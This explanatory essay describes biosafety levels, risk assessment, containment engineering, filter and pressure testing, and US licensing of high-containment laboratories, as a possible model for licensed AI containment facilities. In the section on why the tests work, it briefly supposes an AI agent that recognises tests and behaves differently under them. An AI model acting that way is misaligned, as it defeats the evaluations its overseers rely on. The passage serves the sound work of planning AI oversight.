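# Biosafety levels as a model for AI containment facilities

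## Biosafety levels and how laboratory work is assigned to them

A biosafety level (BSL) is one of four sets of practices, equipment and building features that laboratories adopt for work with infectious microbes and toxins. BSL-1 is suitable for harmless organisms in a teaching laboratory, and BSL-4 for Ebola virus. The scale is about forty years old, and people now refer to it when discussing how to govern artificial intelligence. Some proposals would prohibit general autonomous AI, meaning systems that can pursue a wide range of goals without a human directing each step, but would let a few licensed, secure facilities continue to study it. A government that adopted such a proposal would have to decide what these facilities must contain and who may do what inside them. It might be able to grade them as governments grade pathogen laboratories.

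An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a command line. It runs on a trained model, which consists of a very long list of numbers called weights, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. In these proposals, a licensed facility is a site where a government permits, on conditions, work that it forbids everywhere else, and where it can suspend or withdraw the permission. Laboratories that work at BSL-3 and BSL-4, usually called high-containment laboratories, already operate under something like this arrangement for certain pathogens. How far the comparison holds depends on the details of the biological system, beginning with what a biosafety level describes.

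### The four levels

The US biosafety levels come from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, the current edition of a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) publish jointly. The outline below combines two official summaries. *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026) is a comparison of national rules by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. *Biosafety Level Requirements* is a guide by ASPR, the preparedness branch of the US health department.

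| Level | Typical agents | Practices and primary barriers | Secondary barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood organisms that do not consistently make healthy adults ill | Open bench; coat, gloves, eye protection | A door and a sink |
| BSL-2 | Moderate-risk agents that can cause disease if inhaled, swallowed or spilled on skin | Restricted access during work; safety cabinet for anything that splashes or makes aerosols | Self-closing doors; eyewash station |
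| BSL-3 | Agents that may travel through the air and cause potentially lethal disease | Access control at all times; all work in a cabinet; respirators where necessary; medical surveillance of staff | Two interlocked doors in series; inward airflow; no recirculation of exhaust air |
| BSL-4 | Agents with a high risk of airborne infection, life-threatening disease and no vaccine or treatment | Sealed cabinet or full-body air-supplied suit; change of clothes on entry, shower on exit | Separate building or isolated zone; its own air supply, exhaust and decontamination systems |

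Primary barriers enclose the hazard at the bench. The most important is the biological safety cabinet, a ventilated workspace that draws air away from the worker's face and passes its exhaust through a fine filter. Secondary barriers are features of the building that limit the spread when something goes wrong at the bench. If a technician at BSL-3 drops a flask outside the cabinet, the room is contaminated, but air flows into it from the corridor, and two doors separate the spill from everyone else.

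*Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), a digest of the current US manual by ABSA International, the association of biosafety professionals, explains that each level includes everything in the level below and adds to it. A laboratory can move from BSL-1 to BSL-2 largely by changing habits and buying equipment, but moving to BSL-3 also involves the ventilation and the walls. BSL-4 laboratories have two designs: cabinet laboratories, where workers reach through gloves into a gas-tight box containing the pathogen, and suit laboratories, where workers wear sealed suits and breathe piped air.

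ABSA International also lists, among the agents that belong at BSL-4, relatives of known BSL-4 pathogens whose risk of transmission is unknown. An unfamiliar virus of this kind therefore starts at the highest level and stays there until researchers learn enough to justify a lower one. The biosafety levels contain few other explicit rules for agents whose risks are unknown.

### Risk groups, and where both scales came from

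People often confuse biosafety levels with risk groups, which are also numbered 1 to 4. A risk group classifies the pathogen itself, without considering what a laboratory will do with it. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) gives the definitions that NIH, CDC and the World Health Organization (WHO) share. Group 1 agents do not cause disease in healthy adults. Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease, though prevention or treatment may exist. Group 4 agents are likely to cause serious or lethal disease for which there is usually no prevention or treatment.

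These definitions combine two kinds of risk. Groups 3 and 4 both carry a high risk to the infected person, but only group 4 also carries a high risk to the community. The definitions also depend on what medicine can prevent or treat, so a good vaccine could move an unchanged virus to a lower group.

Both scales grew out of laboratory accidents. In 1949 Sulkin and Pike sent questionnaires to about 5,000 laboratories and, according to Garbuglia and colleagues, identified 1,342 infections caught at work, 39 of them fatal. Much of the early engineering came from the US Army's biological warfare laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland, where the safety director, Arnold Wedum, studied how ordinary bench work releases microbes into the air. *Global Safety and Health* (2025), a history of these laboratories, credits his group with the prototype of the first gas-tight cabinet and also covers his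 later papers. By 1961 Wedum was arguing that equipment and written procedures would not be enough without education, clear policies and strict enforcement.

A 1965 paper by R. C. Allen and colleagues already graded pathogens and laboratories separately, with pathogens graded by hazard from A to H and laboratories by containment from 1 to 3. For several of the more dangerous classes, the choice of containment required a biohazard committee's approval. The division of pathogens into four classes dates from 1969, when the US Public Health Service published it in a booklet. Garbuglia and colleagues trace the same four grades to a paper that Wedum published that year.

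At the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, organised by the biochemist Paul Berg, scientists discussed how to contain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms. Wedum had records of infections to reason from, but nobody had yet observed the hazards of recombinant DNA, so the scientists had to match precautions to conjectured risks. Asilomar is probably the closest precedent in this history for containing AI. WHO issued the first edition of its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* in 1983, with requirements for BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories, and CDC and NIH followed with the first BMBL in 1984.

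### Why a level belongs to an activity

The risk of laboratory work depends on the agent, the procedure and the competence of the people carrying it out, so a pathogen's risk group does not by itself determine the biosafety level required. The foreword to WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) calls it a misconception that a group 3 pathogen automatically belongs in a BSL-3 laboratory, and attributes this to the way earlier editions laid out the two classifications.

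Biosafety assessments distinguish between hazard and risk. A hazard is something that could do harm, while risk combines the likelihood of an incident with the severity of its consequences. WHO gives the example of a vial of blood containing Ebola virus, which poses no risk to laboratory staff until they come into contact with the blood. Staff at Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, begin by considering the hazard of the material, the hosts who might be susceptible to it, and the pathways by which it could reach them.

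ASPR defines biosafety levels as designations for projects or activities. The term "BSL-3 laboratory" is shorthand for a building fit to house BSL-3 work, and the same building can house BSL-2 work on other days. NIH officials told GAO that the risk group is a starting point for assessing agents that the BMBL does not list. The risk group often matches the biosafety level assigned after the assessment, but not always. For example, Stony Brook University advises its researchers that some group 3 agents may be safe to handle at BSL-2 under certain conditions.

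Several entries in the current BMBL only make sense on this reading. For *Burkholderia pseudomallei*, the bacterium that causes melioidosis, a severe tropical infection, ABSA International reports that the sixth edition moved most handling of contaminated samples up to BSL-3 but kept BSL-2 for the first step of diagnosis, in which a technician cultures a possibly infectious clinical sample. For strains of *Chlamydia psittaci* that do not come from birds, the recommendation may be a BSL-2 laboratory with BSL-3 practices, so although each level combines practices and facilities, the manual sometimes assigns them separately.

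### The risk assessment step by step

CDC calls "protocol-driven risk assessment" the core principle of the BMBL, reasoning that no single document could list every combination of risk and precaution. The assessment has six steps, which Stony Brook University explains clearly in the version it wrote for its own staff.

The researcher begins with the agent's hazards: how it infects, which species it can infect, how small a dose is enough to cause infection, how severe the disease is, and whether there is a vaccine or treatment. The agent's risk group summarises much of this.

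The next factor is the hazard of the procedure. Needles, animals, and large or concentrated volumes all raise the risk, but the main worry is anything that makes an aerosol, such as pipetting, blending or spinning samples in a centrifuge. Workers usually notice a needlestick, a splash or a bite, but they don't notice breathing in a fine mist. According to Stony Brook University, investigators suspect that aerosols caused up to 80% of reported laboratory infections.

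After assessing both kinds of hazard, the researcher picks a biosafety level and adds any further precautions the experiment needs. Others then review the choice, including a biosafety professional, a subject expert, and the institutional biosafety committee, which WHO describes as an independent review group that reports to senior management. The committee is independent of the researcher, but it belongs to the institution that wants the research done. Its review is strongly recommended, but mandatory only if a regulator or funder requires it.

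Two steps remain after the paperwork. Someone has to check that the staff are proficient and the safety equipment is sound. The institution also has to review the whole assessment regularly, especially when procedures or equipment change, because the level chosen for an earlier experiment may be wrong for the current one.

SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, illustrates these steps well because different laboratories handled it in very different ways. When a hospital laboratory tests a patient's swab, a technician adds a chemical that breaks the virus apart, extracts its genetic material and runs a polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of that material until there is enough to detect. Live virus is present only at the start, and only in the amount the patient shed. US guidance during the pandemic allowed this work at BSL-2.

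A research group testing whether a drug stops the virus from multiplying has to grow the virus in cell culture. Every flask holds live virus, usually at much higher concentrations than in a swab, and people pipette it for weeks. The same guidance put this work at BSL-3.

The first step of the assessment gives the same result for both laboratories, because the virus, the disease it causes and the lack of a vaccine in early 2020 are the same for both. Their results differ at the second step. WHO (2021) used this virus as the example when explaining its new manual and described an even wider range of work, from rapid tests done outside laboratories to the isolation of live virus under heightened controls.

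An inspector who knows only what is in a laboratory's freezer therefore cannot tell which level the laboratory needs. The inspector has to know the protocols. Something similar is likely to be true of AI, where a set of model weights in storage, the same model answering test questions, and an agent running that model with access to the internet are three different activities. (The AI Safety Levels of Anthropic, an AI developer, tie safeguards to what a model is capable of, which on the face of it makes them more like risk groups.)

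The assessment is still subjective, so two competent committees can disagree about the same protocol. ABSA International points out that NIH acknowledges this subjectivity in its guidelines for genetic research.

### One bacterium, two risk groups

Risk groups vary from country to country, even though they ought to be the more objective of the two scales because they concern only the pathogen. The NIH puts *Bacillus anthracis*, the bacterium that causes anthrax, in group 2. According to ABSA International's database, the European Union, Canada, Australia and New Zealand put it in group 3, and Singapore does the same for all but certain weakened strains.

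Anthrax can defensibly be placed in either risk group 2 or risk group 3. Inhaled spores can kill quickly, which argues for group 3. But the disease hardly ever passes from one person to another, and antibiotics work if doctors give them early, which argues for group 2. National classifiers also consider whether a disease is native to their country and whether a strain is weakened. The biosafety specialist Jay Bickell concludes in *Behind the Biohazard Sign* that regulation by risk group is hard to write, since a single species may include strains of very different virulence.

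Despite its lower American grade, the anthrax bacterium is also a select agent in the United States, one of the pathogens and toxins whose possession, use and transfer require federal registration. The risk group reflects how severe a disease the organism causes in people and how well medicine can prevent or treat it. The US government keeps the separate select agent list to account for how attractive an organism would be to a thief or a terrorist.

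### WHO's move away from fixed levels

In the fourth edition of its manual, WHO replaced the four levels with three sets of measures. Core requirements apply to all work with biological agents, even where the risk is minimal. A laboratory selects from the heightened control measures when its assessment shows that the core requirements will not reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Maximum containment measures are for work in which an exposure or release could be catastrophic.

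Under fixed levels, a laboratory manager whose procedure exceeds BSL-2 needs BSL-3, which comes as a package of airflow, doors, cabinets and practices. Under WHO's scheme, the manager assesses the procedure's risk without any precautions, which WHO calls the initial risk, then selects measures to reduce it and assesses the residual risk. A cabinet and respirators may be enough, and rebuilding the ventilation might add little. If the residual risk is acceptable, the work can go ahead. Otherwise, the laboratory adds measures or does not do the work.

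One of WHO's reasons was the confusion between risk groups and levels. Another was that, since the third edition of 2004, PCR and other molecular methods had replaced the much riskier culturing of pathogens as the main way to diagnose many infections, so much of the work on dangerous agents had become safer than the agents' risk groups would suggest. WHO also considered cost, because it writes for countries with very different budgets, and an elaborate ventilation system that a laboratory can't afford to repair may be worse than a simple one that works. Its assessment includes questions that are absent from most accounts of the BMBL, such as whether the laboratory has the resources to maintain a control measure after installing it.

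The last reason comes from a review of recent laboratory infections, cited by WHO, which found that human factors rather than engineering failures caused most of the cases. These factors included missing or misused protective equipment, ignored risk assessments, needlestick injuries and poor training. If most infections happen this way, a rule that directs a laboratory's budget toward its building may improve safety less than it appears to.

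But a label such as "BSL-3" lets a funder, an inspector or a colleague about to ship a sample hold a laboratory to a known list of features. When each laboratory composes its own list, these outsiders have to read the assessment and judge whether the reasoning is sound, which takes more skill and time. The people who decide what risk is acceptable may also be the people who want to do the experiment. WHO asks for standardised, repeatable assessments to guard against this, and that may be sufficient in a country with a strong regulator. Elsewhere there may be nobody to check. Garbuglia and colleagues report that 32 of the 34 African countries with at least one BSL-3 laboratory lack biosafety regulations, legislation or mandatory training. Six years after WHO's change, they recommend moving in the opposite direction, towards more standardisation of both management and minimum infrastructure.

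The two manuals are more alike than they look. An American laboratory uses a risk assessment to choose a biosafety level, to which it may add precautions, while a laboratory that follows WHO uses a very similar assessment to choose a list of measures. Countries differ much more in their scales and labels than in their use of risk assessment. GAO found that nine of the ten G20 members it compared with the United States had at least somewhat comparable language on risk assessment.

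The two approaches are nearly the same at the highest level of containment. WHO describes its maximum containment measures as highly detailed and stringent, and the same description fits BSL-4. So WHO gives laboratories discretion where a misjudgement would probably harm a few people, and removes most of it where a misjudgement could be a disaster. A designer of AI containment tiers who wanted to borrow the flexible approach would have to say which of these situations an AI facility resembles. For the systems covered by the prohibition proposals, it is presumably the one where a misjudgement could be a disaster.

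### Verification, certification, accreditation and licence

Deciding that an experiment needs BSL-3 is separate from establishing that a particular laboratory provides it. Four kinds of assurance help to establish the latter, though the terms for them overlap in ordinary use. Verification means testing a facility's containment systems, before it opens and at intervals afterwards, to confirm that they work as designed. Certification is a statement by a competent body that a facility, system or process meets defined requirements; in WHO's glossary, that body has to be a third party. Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory, or a body that certifies or inspects others, is competent and impartial. A licence is legal permission from a government to operate a facility or hold a hazardous material, and the government can suspend or withdraw that permission.

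Accreditation, certification, verification and licensing do not imply one another. Garbuglia and colleagues stress that a laboratory may be accredited for the accuracy of its blood tests without anyone having certified its containment. An engineer may verify that air flows inward through every door of a building that is not licensed to hold anything dangerous. A biosafety level is none of these four things. CDC emphasises that the BMBL is advisory, though it recognises that some people use it as a regulation. In the United States, legal obligations come from other rules. Institutions that take NIH money for research on recombinant or synthetic genetic material must follow NIH's guidelines for all such research, and anyone who holds a select agent must comply with the federal regulations on it or face penalties.

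## How BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories are built and tested

A pathogen could leave a laboratory in the air, on a person, in waste water, in solid waste or on equipment. Builders of high-containment laboratories put barriers on these routes, and testing is largely a matter of checking each barrier separately. BSL-4 laboratories often have a second barrier behind the first, and they treat waste water that many BSL-3 laboratories send straight to the sewer.

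In the table below, the BSL-4 column mostly follows CDC's *Inspection Checklist for BSL-4 Core Laboratories*, a form for US inspectors. The BSL-3 column combines US practice with the Government of Canada's *Canadian Biosafety Standard, Third Edition*, published in 2022. Canada's containment levels CL3 and CL4 correspond to BSL-3 and BSL-4.

| Route | BSL-3 | BSL-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Air | Inward airflow; safety cabinets; a filter on the exhaust in some countries and laboratories | Inward airflow from a dedicated ventilation system; two filters in series on the exhaust |
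| People | Two interlocked doors; protective clothing that stays inside | Complete change of clothes; sealed suit and chemical shower, or gas-tight cabinets; body shower |
| Waste water | Treatment for certain pathogens only | Treatment of all laboratory effluent, preferably by heat |
| Solid waste | Autoclave (a pressurised steam chamber) or another proven method | Autoclave built through the laboratory wall, with interlocked doors |
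| Equipment | Disinfection before removal | Autoclave, fumigation chamber or dunk tank (a trough of disinfectant) at the boundary |

### Air

The exhaust fans in a high-containment laboratory pull out slightly more air than the supply fans push in, so the pressure inside is a little lower than in the corridor and air flows inward through door gaps and any unnoticed cracks. Bauers and Donovan, in *Biosafety Laboratory Pressure Control During Failure Modes*, quote an older NIH design manual that set the pressure difference at 12.5 to 25 pascals, compared with ordinary air pressure of about 100,000 pascals. The manual allowed the pressure to stray outside that range for at most two minutes, and to become positive, so that air pushes outward, for at most 30 seconds.

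The most dangerous fan failure is an exhaust fan that stops while the supply fan keeps running, because air then builds up in the room and leaks out under the doors. If the supply fan stops instead, the pressure inside only falls further. That probably explains why CDC requires spare exhaust fans at BSL-4 but only recommends spare supply fans. Both CDC and the Government of Canada require an interlock, which automatically shuts down or diverts the supply air when the exhaust fails. The interlock can be hard-wired between the fans or programmed into the computer that runs the ventilation.

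Inward airflow depends on power, sensors and working fans. At CL4, Canada also requires filters on the incoming air, because they work without any of these and would catch anything that drifted back up the supply duct during a failure. At lower levels, dampers that close automatically may do the same job.

The standard filter is the HEPA (high-efficiency particulate air) filter, a pleated mat of fine fibres. Manufacturers rate it to stop at least 99.97% of particles 0.3 micrometres across, which is close to the hardest size to catch. Larger particles run into the fibres, and much smaller ones move about randomly until they hit one. Canada requires one stage of HEPA filtration on the exhaust at CL3 and two at CL4. In the United States, a BSL-3 laboratory may have no exhaust filter. On its annual checklist, the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates the holders of select agents, asks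 for filter certification only where filters are present.

The safety cabinet is the main protection at BSL-3, since little should reach the room's air if staff handle pathogens only inside it. *BMBL 6 Appendix A*, the US manual's guide to these cabinets, describes three classes. A Class II cabinet, the usual kind, has an open front, with air flowing in past the worker's arms and filtered air flowing down over the samples. Class III cabinets are gas-tight and are used in BSL-4 cabinet laboratories. According to the guide, cabinets are protective when people follow appropriate practices, and a worker who sweeps an arm quickly out of a Class II cabinet can drag contaminated air out with it.

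### What passes two filters

A filter that stops 99.97% of particles lets 3 in 10,000 through. Suppose an accident puts a billion particles of the rated size into the exhaust duct. The first filter lets 300,000 of them pass. If the second filter stops the same share of what reaches it, 90 particles get out, or 9 in 100 million.

The multiplication is valid only if the two filters are independent, meaning that a particle that got past the first filter has the same chance as any other of getting past the second, and that whatever damages one filter does not damage the other. The assumption about particles is reasonable, because the filters are rated at a particle size that is hard to catch. The assumption about damage is weaker, because steam could soak both filters, a pressure surge could tear both, and a careless contractor could seat both badly in their frames.

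Even a rare shared fault can account for most of the particles that escape. If one laboratory in a thousand has such a fault, and each of its filters lets 1% of particles through, 100,000 of the billion particles escape from that laboratory. The average across all thousand laboratories rises from 90 to about 190, and more particles escape from the faulty laboratory than from the other 999 together.

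Testers have to check each filter separately. They release a fine aerosol upstream and move a probe across the downstream face, looking for spots where particles come through. Testing two filters as a unit would miss many leaks. If one filter leaks 1% and the other is sound, the pair still stops 99.9997% of particles, more than a single perfect filter would. CDC therefore requires BSL-4 filter housings that let a tester scan each filter on its own, and it requires annual tests.

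### People, water, waste and equipment

In a BSL-4 suit laboratory, a worker takes off all personal clothing in an outer change room, puts on laboratory clothing, and then gets into a full-body suit fed by an air hose. The supplied air keeps the pressure inside the suit higher than in the room, so air flows out through a small tear. On the way out, the worker disinfects the suit in a chemical shower, takes off the suit and the laboratory clothing, and then takes an ordinary shower. Staff treat the laboratory clothing as contaminated and decontaminate it before it goes to the laundry.

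The CDC requires BSL-4 laboratories to decontaminate the water from chemical showers, sinks, floor drains and autoclaves before it reaches the public sewer. Water from body showers and toilets may go to the sewer untreated, presumably because people reach these only after passing the other barriers. The Government of Canada requires CL3 laboratories to have a treatment system for drain water only if staff handle animal pathogens that do not occur naturally in the country.

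Air can also travel through drains. Plumbers block it with a U-shaped bend full of water, and Canada advises that a water depth of 125 millimetres is enough in most facilities. Water that deep resists about 1,200 pascals, some fifty times the largest working pressure in the older NIH manual.

Solid waste leaves a BSL-4 laboratory through an autoclave with one door on each side of the wall. Only one door can open at a time, and the outer door stays locked until the steam cycle has finished. Equipment that heat would ruin goes through a fumigation chamber or a dunk tank.

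Researchers sometimes want to take biological material out of a BSL-4 laboratory, for instance to analyse a virus's genetic material in an ordinary laboratory. They seal the sample in a leak-proof container, seal that inside an unbreakable one, and pass both through disinfectant. Nobody may open the inner container outside BSL-4 unless staff have killed the pathogen by a validated method, such as gamma irradiation. The laboratory must have its own test data showing that the method leaves nothing alive. The main barrier for this material is therefore a laboratory procedure, and inspecting the building would not reveal a mistake in it.

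### Pressure decay testing

Engineers test how tightly a room is sealed by closing its doors and dampers, pumping air in or out until the pressure differs from the pressure outside by a set amount, then shutting off the pump and watching the gauge. In a perfectly sealed room at constant temperature, the reading would not change. The Government of Canada accepts a CL4 (BSL-4) room if it loses no more than 50% of its maximum operational pressure over 20 minutes, in two consecutive tests. The previous edition of the Canadian standard allowed a room to lose at most 250 pascals in 20 minutes from a starting pressure of 500 pascals. *Boundary Integrity Testing of CL3 (BSL3) Biological Containment Laboratories* (Ziegler and Tremblay, 2019), a white paper from the engineering firm Merrick, lists that edition's figures in a review of national rules.

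These limits allow very little leakage. A room of 100 cubic metres that falls from 500 to 250 pascals has lost about 250 litres of air, or 0.2 litres per second, at pressures at least ten times those of normal operation. The test is also sensitive to temperature. Warming the air in a sealed room by one degree Celsius raises its pressure by about 350 pascals, which is more than the permitted loss, so a slight change in temperature could hide a leak or be mistaken for one. Requiring two passes in a row gives some protection against such errors.

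Under the US verification policy for BSL-4, pressure decay testing is an optional way to find cracks and faulty door seals. For ordinary BSL-3 rooms, Ziegler and Tremblay found no numerical limit on leakage in either the US manual or the Canadian standard. Canadian testers hold a smoke pencil, which gives off a thin stream of smoke, near each seal and watch which way the smoke drifts. American guidance called for sealed surfaces without defining "sealed", and Ziegler and Tremblay say such wording leads to arguments on building sites.

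Other countries do set numerical leakage limits for BSL-3 rooms. Australia and New Zealand recommend that a room leak no more than 2 litres per second at 200 pascals, though up to 20 may be acceptable if the laboratory takes precautions during fumigation. The German guideline allows 0.036 litres per second at 250 pascals for each square metre of wall, floor and ceiling. Ziegler and Tremblay prefer limits that grow with the size of the room, since a fixed limit requires tighter construction in a large room than in a small one. Defenders of the fixed limit reply that it encourages designers to build smaller, safer rooms, and that if the limit grew with room size, all of a large room's permitted leakage might come through a single hole.

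Ziegler and Tremblay recommend a leakage limit of 0.139 litres per second per square metre at 250 pascals, borrowed from US agricultural greenhouses. They call it challenging but achievable, and 55% of the rooms in their data met it. It may be a sensible standard for builders, but the share of existing rooms that meet it doesn't show how much leakage is safe.

They also argue that the main danger from a leaky BSL-3 room is the gas that staff use to disinfect it. Inward airflow keeps microbes in the room during normal work, but staff usually shut off the ventilation to fumigate, and the poisonous gas can then seep into neighboring rooms.

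### Testing what happens when something fails

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Policy Statement* (2023) on BSL-4 laboratories, issued that February, requires tests in which staff deliberately make parts of the ventilation fail, because a laboratory whose airflow is normally correct can lose it when the power goes out. US regulations require only that containment be "sufficient" for the select agent, and the policy specifies tests for meeting that standard. The Program had had a similar policy for BSL-3 laboratories since 2011. It published a draft for BSL-4 in January 2022 because it saw a need to state clearly what it expected of those laboratories too, according to its slides, *Policy Statement for BSL-4 and ABSL-4 Laboratory Verification* (2023).

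A BSL-4 laboratory must run the tests before it opens, every year after that, and after any major change to the ventilation or repair of a major problem. The policy defines a year as 365 days, so a laboratory cannot test in January of one year and then wait until December of the next.

Staff first stop a supply or exhaust fan to check that the spare takes over. Next they simulate a power failure to check that backup power starts automatically. Finally they test the return to normal power, because the equipment switches over again and the pressure in the laboratory rises if the supply fans reach full speed before the exhaust fans.

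The laboratory passes if no air escapes the containment boundary during these tests, even if air moves the wrong way between two rooms within it. As evidence, the laboratory can use the pressure records of its building automation system, the computer that controls the fans and dampers. However, a system that logs the pressure once a minute may miss a ten-second reversal. Tradeline (2014), a publisher for people who plan laboratory buildings, quoted a specialist who often found systems recording at intervals too long to prove to CDC that air had never reversed.

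Tradeline also described a case in which a faulty pressure sensor gave the control system wrong information. The exhaust fans slowed down as expected, but the supply fans kept running, and the pressure lifted the suspended ceiling by 2½ inches (about 6 centimetres) and damaged gas pipes that passed through it. Checking each fan separately during maintenance would not have revealed the fault, because all the fans were in working order.

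The requirements for BSL-3 are looser. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Policy Statement* (2014) for BSL-3 requires someone with experience of the ventilation system to test it under failure conditions before the laboratory opens, but the tests need repeating only after a major change or problem. The laboratory also doesn't need a spare fan or backup power. Without them, it passes if the air comes to rest when the fans stop.

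The BSL-3 policy also distinguishes positive pressure from escaping air. If the gauge shows a brief, weak positive reading, staff may repeat the test with a smoke stick at the foot of the closed laboratory door to see whether the smoke moves outward. The anteroom counts as part of the containment area, so the laboratory still passes if air reaches the anteroom but goes no further.

Canada requires high-containment laboratories to simulate fan and power failures when they are commissioned and every ten years after that. A laboratory passes if its alarms and interlocks work and air does not keep flowing the wrong way at critical doors, a wording that allows a momentary reversal. The US policy requires more frequent testing for BSL-4 laboratories but does not require repeat tests for BSL-3.

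### The annual checks

Failure tests are one part of verification. The Program also publishes annual checklists for BSL-3 and BSL-4. The two cover many of the same systems, but the BSL-4 checklist requires more measurement.

| What staff check | BSL-3 | BSL-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Response to fan and power failures | Before opening and after major changes or problems | The same, and every 365 days |
| Pressure and airflow gauges | Comparison with the airflow that staff observe; calibration only recommended | Recalibration |
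| Ventilation filters | Certification, if the laboratory has filters | Integrity tests, which also cover filters on plumbing vents and decontamination systems |
| Decontamination systems | Confirmation that they operate correctly | Comparison with validated settings, plus a test with living organisms |
| Breathing air for suits | Not on the list | Quality of the main and backup supplies |
| Safety cabinets and alarms | Certification of cabinets; test of all alarms | The same |
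| Walls, floors and ceilings | Annual search for cracks and unsealed openings | Continuing surveillance and repair |

Between annual checks, BSL-4 laboratories must also maintain fans and backup power routinely and test the interlocks and manual overrides. CDC also calls for inspecting the essential containment and life-support systems every day before work begins.

The laboratory runs the tests itself or hires someone to run them, and documents the results. Government inspectors then examine the documents.

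### What triggers a new test

A test result describes the building on the day of the test, so the Federal Select Agent Program lists events after which a BSL-4 laboratory has to verify its ventilation again. The changes it gives as examples are:

- replacement or repair of supply or exhaust fans;
- replacement, repair or modification of dampers, duct valves or ventilation controls;
- changes to the logic programming of the building automation system;
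- structural changes to the containment area;
- addition or removal of decontamination systems or of safety cabinets connected directly to the ducts;
- any event that compromises the containment envelope.

Some problems also require a new test after staff have fixed them, including recurring ventilation failures, alarms that do not work, duct-connected cabinets that do not perform as designed, and failures of the interlock between supply and exhaust. The BSL-3 list is slightly shorter. For example, it includes replacing a fan but doesn't mention repairing one. It does include finding that air flows the wrong way under normal conditions.

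Changes to the control software appear on both lists. A programmer can change how the supply fans respond to a stopped exhaust fan without altering any duct, fan or wall. A mistake in that edit could go unnoticed for months, until an exhaust fan stopped. The Program treats software edits, including small ones, the same way it treats a new fan.

Frequent software changes would make this rule burdensome, since each one could require a new round of failure tests. A laboratory's control logic can stay the same for years, but developers of AI systems change their software far more often, and the trained model at the centre of an AI facility is itself software.

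### Why these tests work

A virus in an exhaust duct moves with the air and can't seek out the weakest seal or act differently during an inspection. Once engineers know how particles of a given size move through a filter, they know how the virus will move through it too. They can therefore use a test in March to help predict what would happen in an accident in October under the same conditions. The re-test triggers reflect this, since they cover changes to the building and its controls, not changes in the pathogen's behaviour. If an AI agent could recognise a test and adjust its behaviour, engineers could no longer assume that its test results would hold later under the same conditions.

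Instruments can also measure properties of the barriers in pascals, litres per second, degrees or particles. If two testers disagree about whether a room is "sealed", they can settle it with a gauge and an agreed limit. Where there is no agreed limit, as for many BSL-3 rooms, testers have to rely on judgement, even in this mature field.

Testers can check the barriers without releasing a dangerous pathogen. Filters stop particles according to their size and motion, so a harmless aerosol can stand in for a virus. To test heat or chemical treatment, testers use a substitute that is at least as hard to kill as the pathogen. The Government of Canada's guidance on validating chemical showers defines a surrogate pathogen as one with chemical resistance equal to or greater than that of the pathogen in use, so a shower that kills the surrogate should also kill the pathogen. To test an autoclave,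 staff can place biological indicators, usually strips of heat-resistant bacterial spores, in a part of the load that is hard for steam to reach.

Testing with a surrogate organism works only if the surrogate is known to be harder to kill than the pathogen it stands in for. Microbiologists have ranked most microbes well enough to judge this. But prions, the misfolded proteins that cause Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, survive treatments that destroy bacterial spores, so a successful spore test doesn't show that a treatment destroys prions. The Canadian standard has separate requirements for areas where people handle prions. Researchers could not choose a suitable surrogate for a new kind of hazard until they had compared the hazard with something they already understood.

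### What the tests leave out

Each failure test simulates one failure at a time, so a laboratory can pass them all and still be vulnerable to a generator that fails during a power cut or a sensor that gives a false reading while a fan is stopping. The tests also don't check whether the institution chose the right biosafety level for its experiment. They are of little use against theft, because airflow and filters cannot stop an authorised worker from leaving with a vial.

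Tests of the building do not cover how people behave, which is their largest omission. A room can hold its pressure while a worker inside pricks a finger through two layers of gloves, and the review that WHO cited attributed most recent laboratory infections to human factors of this kind. BSL-4 conditions make careful handwork harder. Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues, several of whom worked at institutions with BSL-4 laboratories, report in *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* (2012) that the pressurised suit imposes "tremendous physical limitations" on the wearer.

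Laboratories manage staff conduct through selection and training. In the United States, Shurtleff and colleagues write, medical and behavioural screening of a new worker generally takes one to two months or longer, and the background investigation takes 3 to 24 months. Some institutions also require prior BSL-3 experience. The new worker learns to check a suit for leaks and change its gloves, then enters many times with a mentor, first watching a technique, then helping with it, and finally performing it under supervision. A committee and the laboratory director review the training record before allowing the person to work independently.

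CDC's checklist for BSL-4 also covers conduct. Workers may not bend or recap needles unless they have no alternative and use a hands-free device, and they must not pick up broken glass with their hands. The institution must hold a drill or exercise at least once a year, record what went wrong and who took part, and revise its safety plan as necessary. An inspector who reads the drill report and watches an experiment for an hour will not learn how the same people handle needles at the end of a long shift, and no one has devised a substitute test for that.

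## How governments license and inspect high-containment laboratories

The United States has no general licence for BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratories. Federal law regulates the possession of particular pathogens, and funding agencies attach conditions to research money, so two laboratories with identical walls, fans and filters can face very different oversight. Whether a government inspector ever reads a laboratory's test results depends mostly on which pathogens it holds.

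A company that studies tuberculosis with its investors' money can open and run its laboratory without a federal biosafety inspection. The tuberculosis bacterium travels through the air and researchers normally grow it at BSL-3, but it is not a select agent, so the company doesn't have to register with the Federal Select Agent Program. Because the company takes no NIH money, it has no duty to follow NIH's guidelines, and the BMBL is only advice. Ordinary workplace-safety law still applies, and some cities have their own rules (Boston requires permits for BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories). If the company wanted a single vial of plague bacteria, it would need federal registration first, and inspectors could then arrive without notice.

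### Registration, people and plans

The CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Select Agent Program. An institution that wants to hold a select agent applies to the CDC, which covers threats to human health, or to the Department of Agriculture, which covers threats to animals and plants. The application names the agents and strains, the rooms, the principal investigators and their intended work. Registration covers only that combination, so the institution breaks the rules if it keeps a registered agent in an unregistered room or starts work it did not describe in the application.

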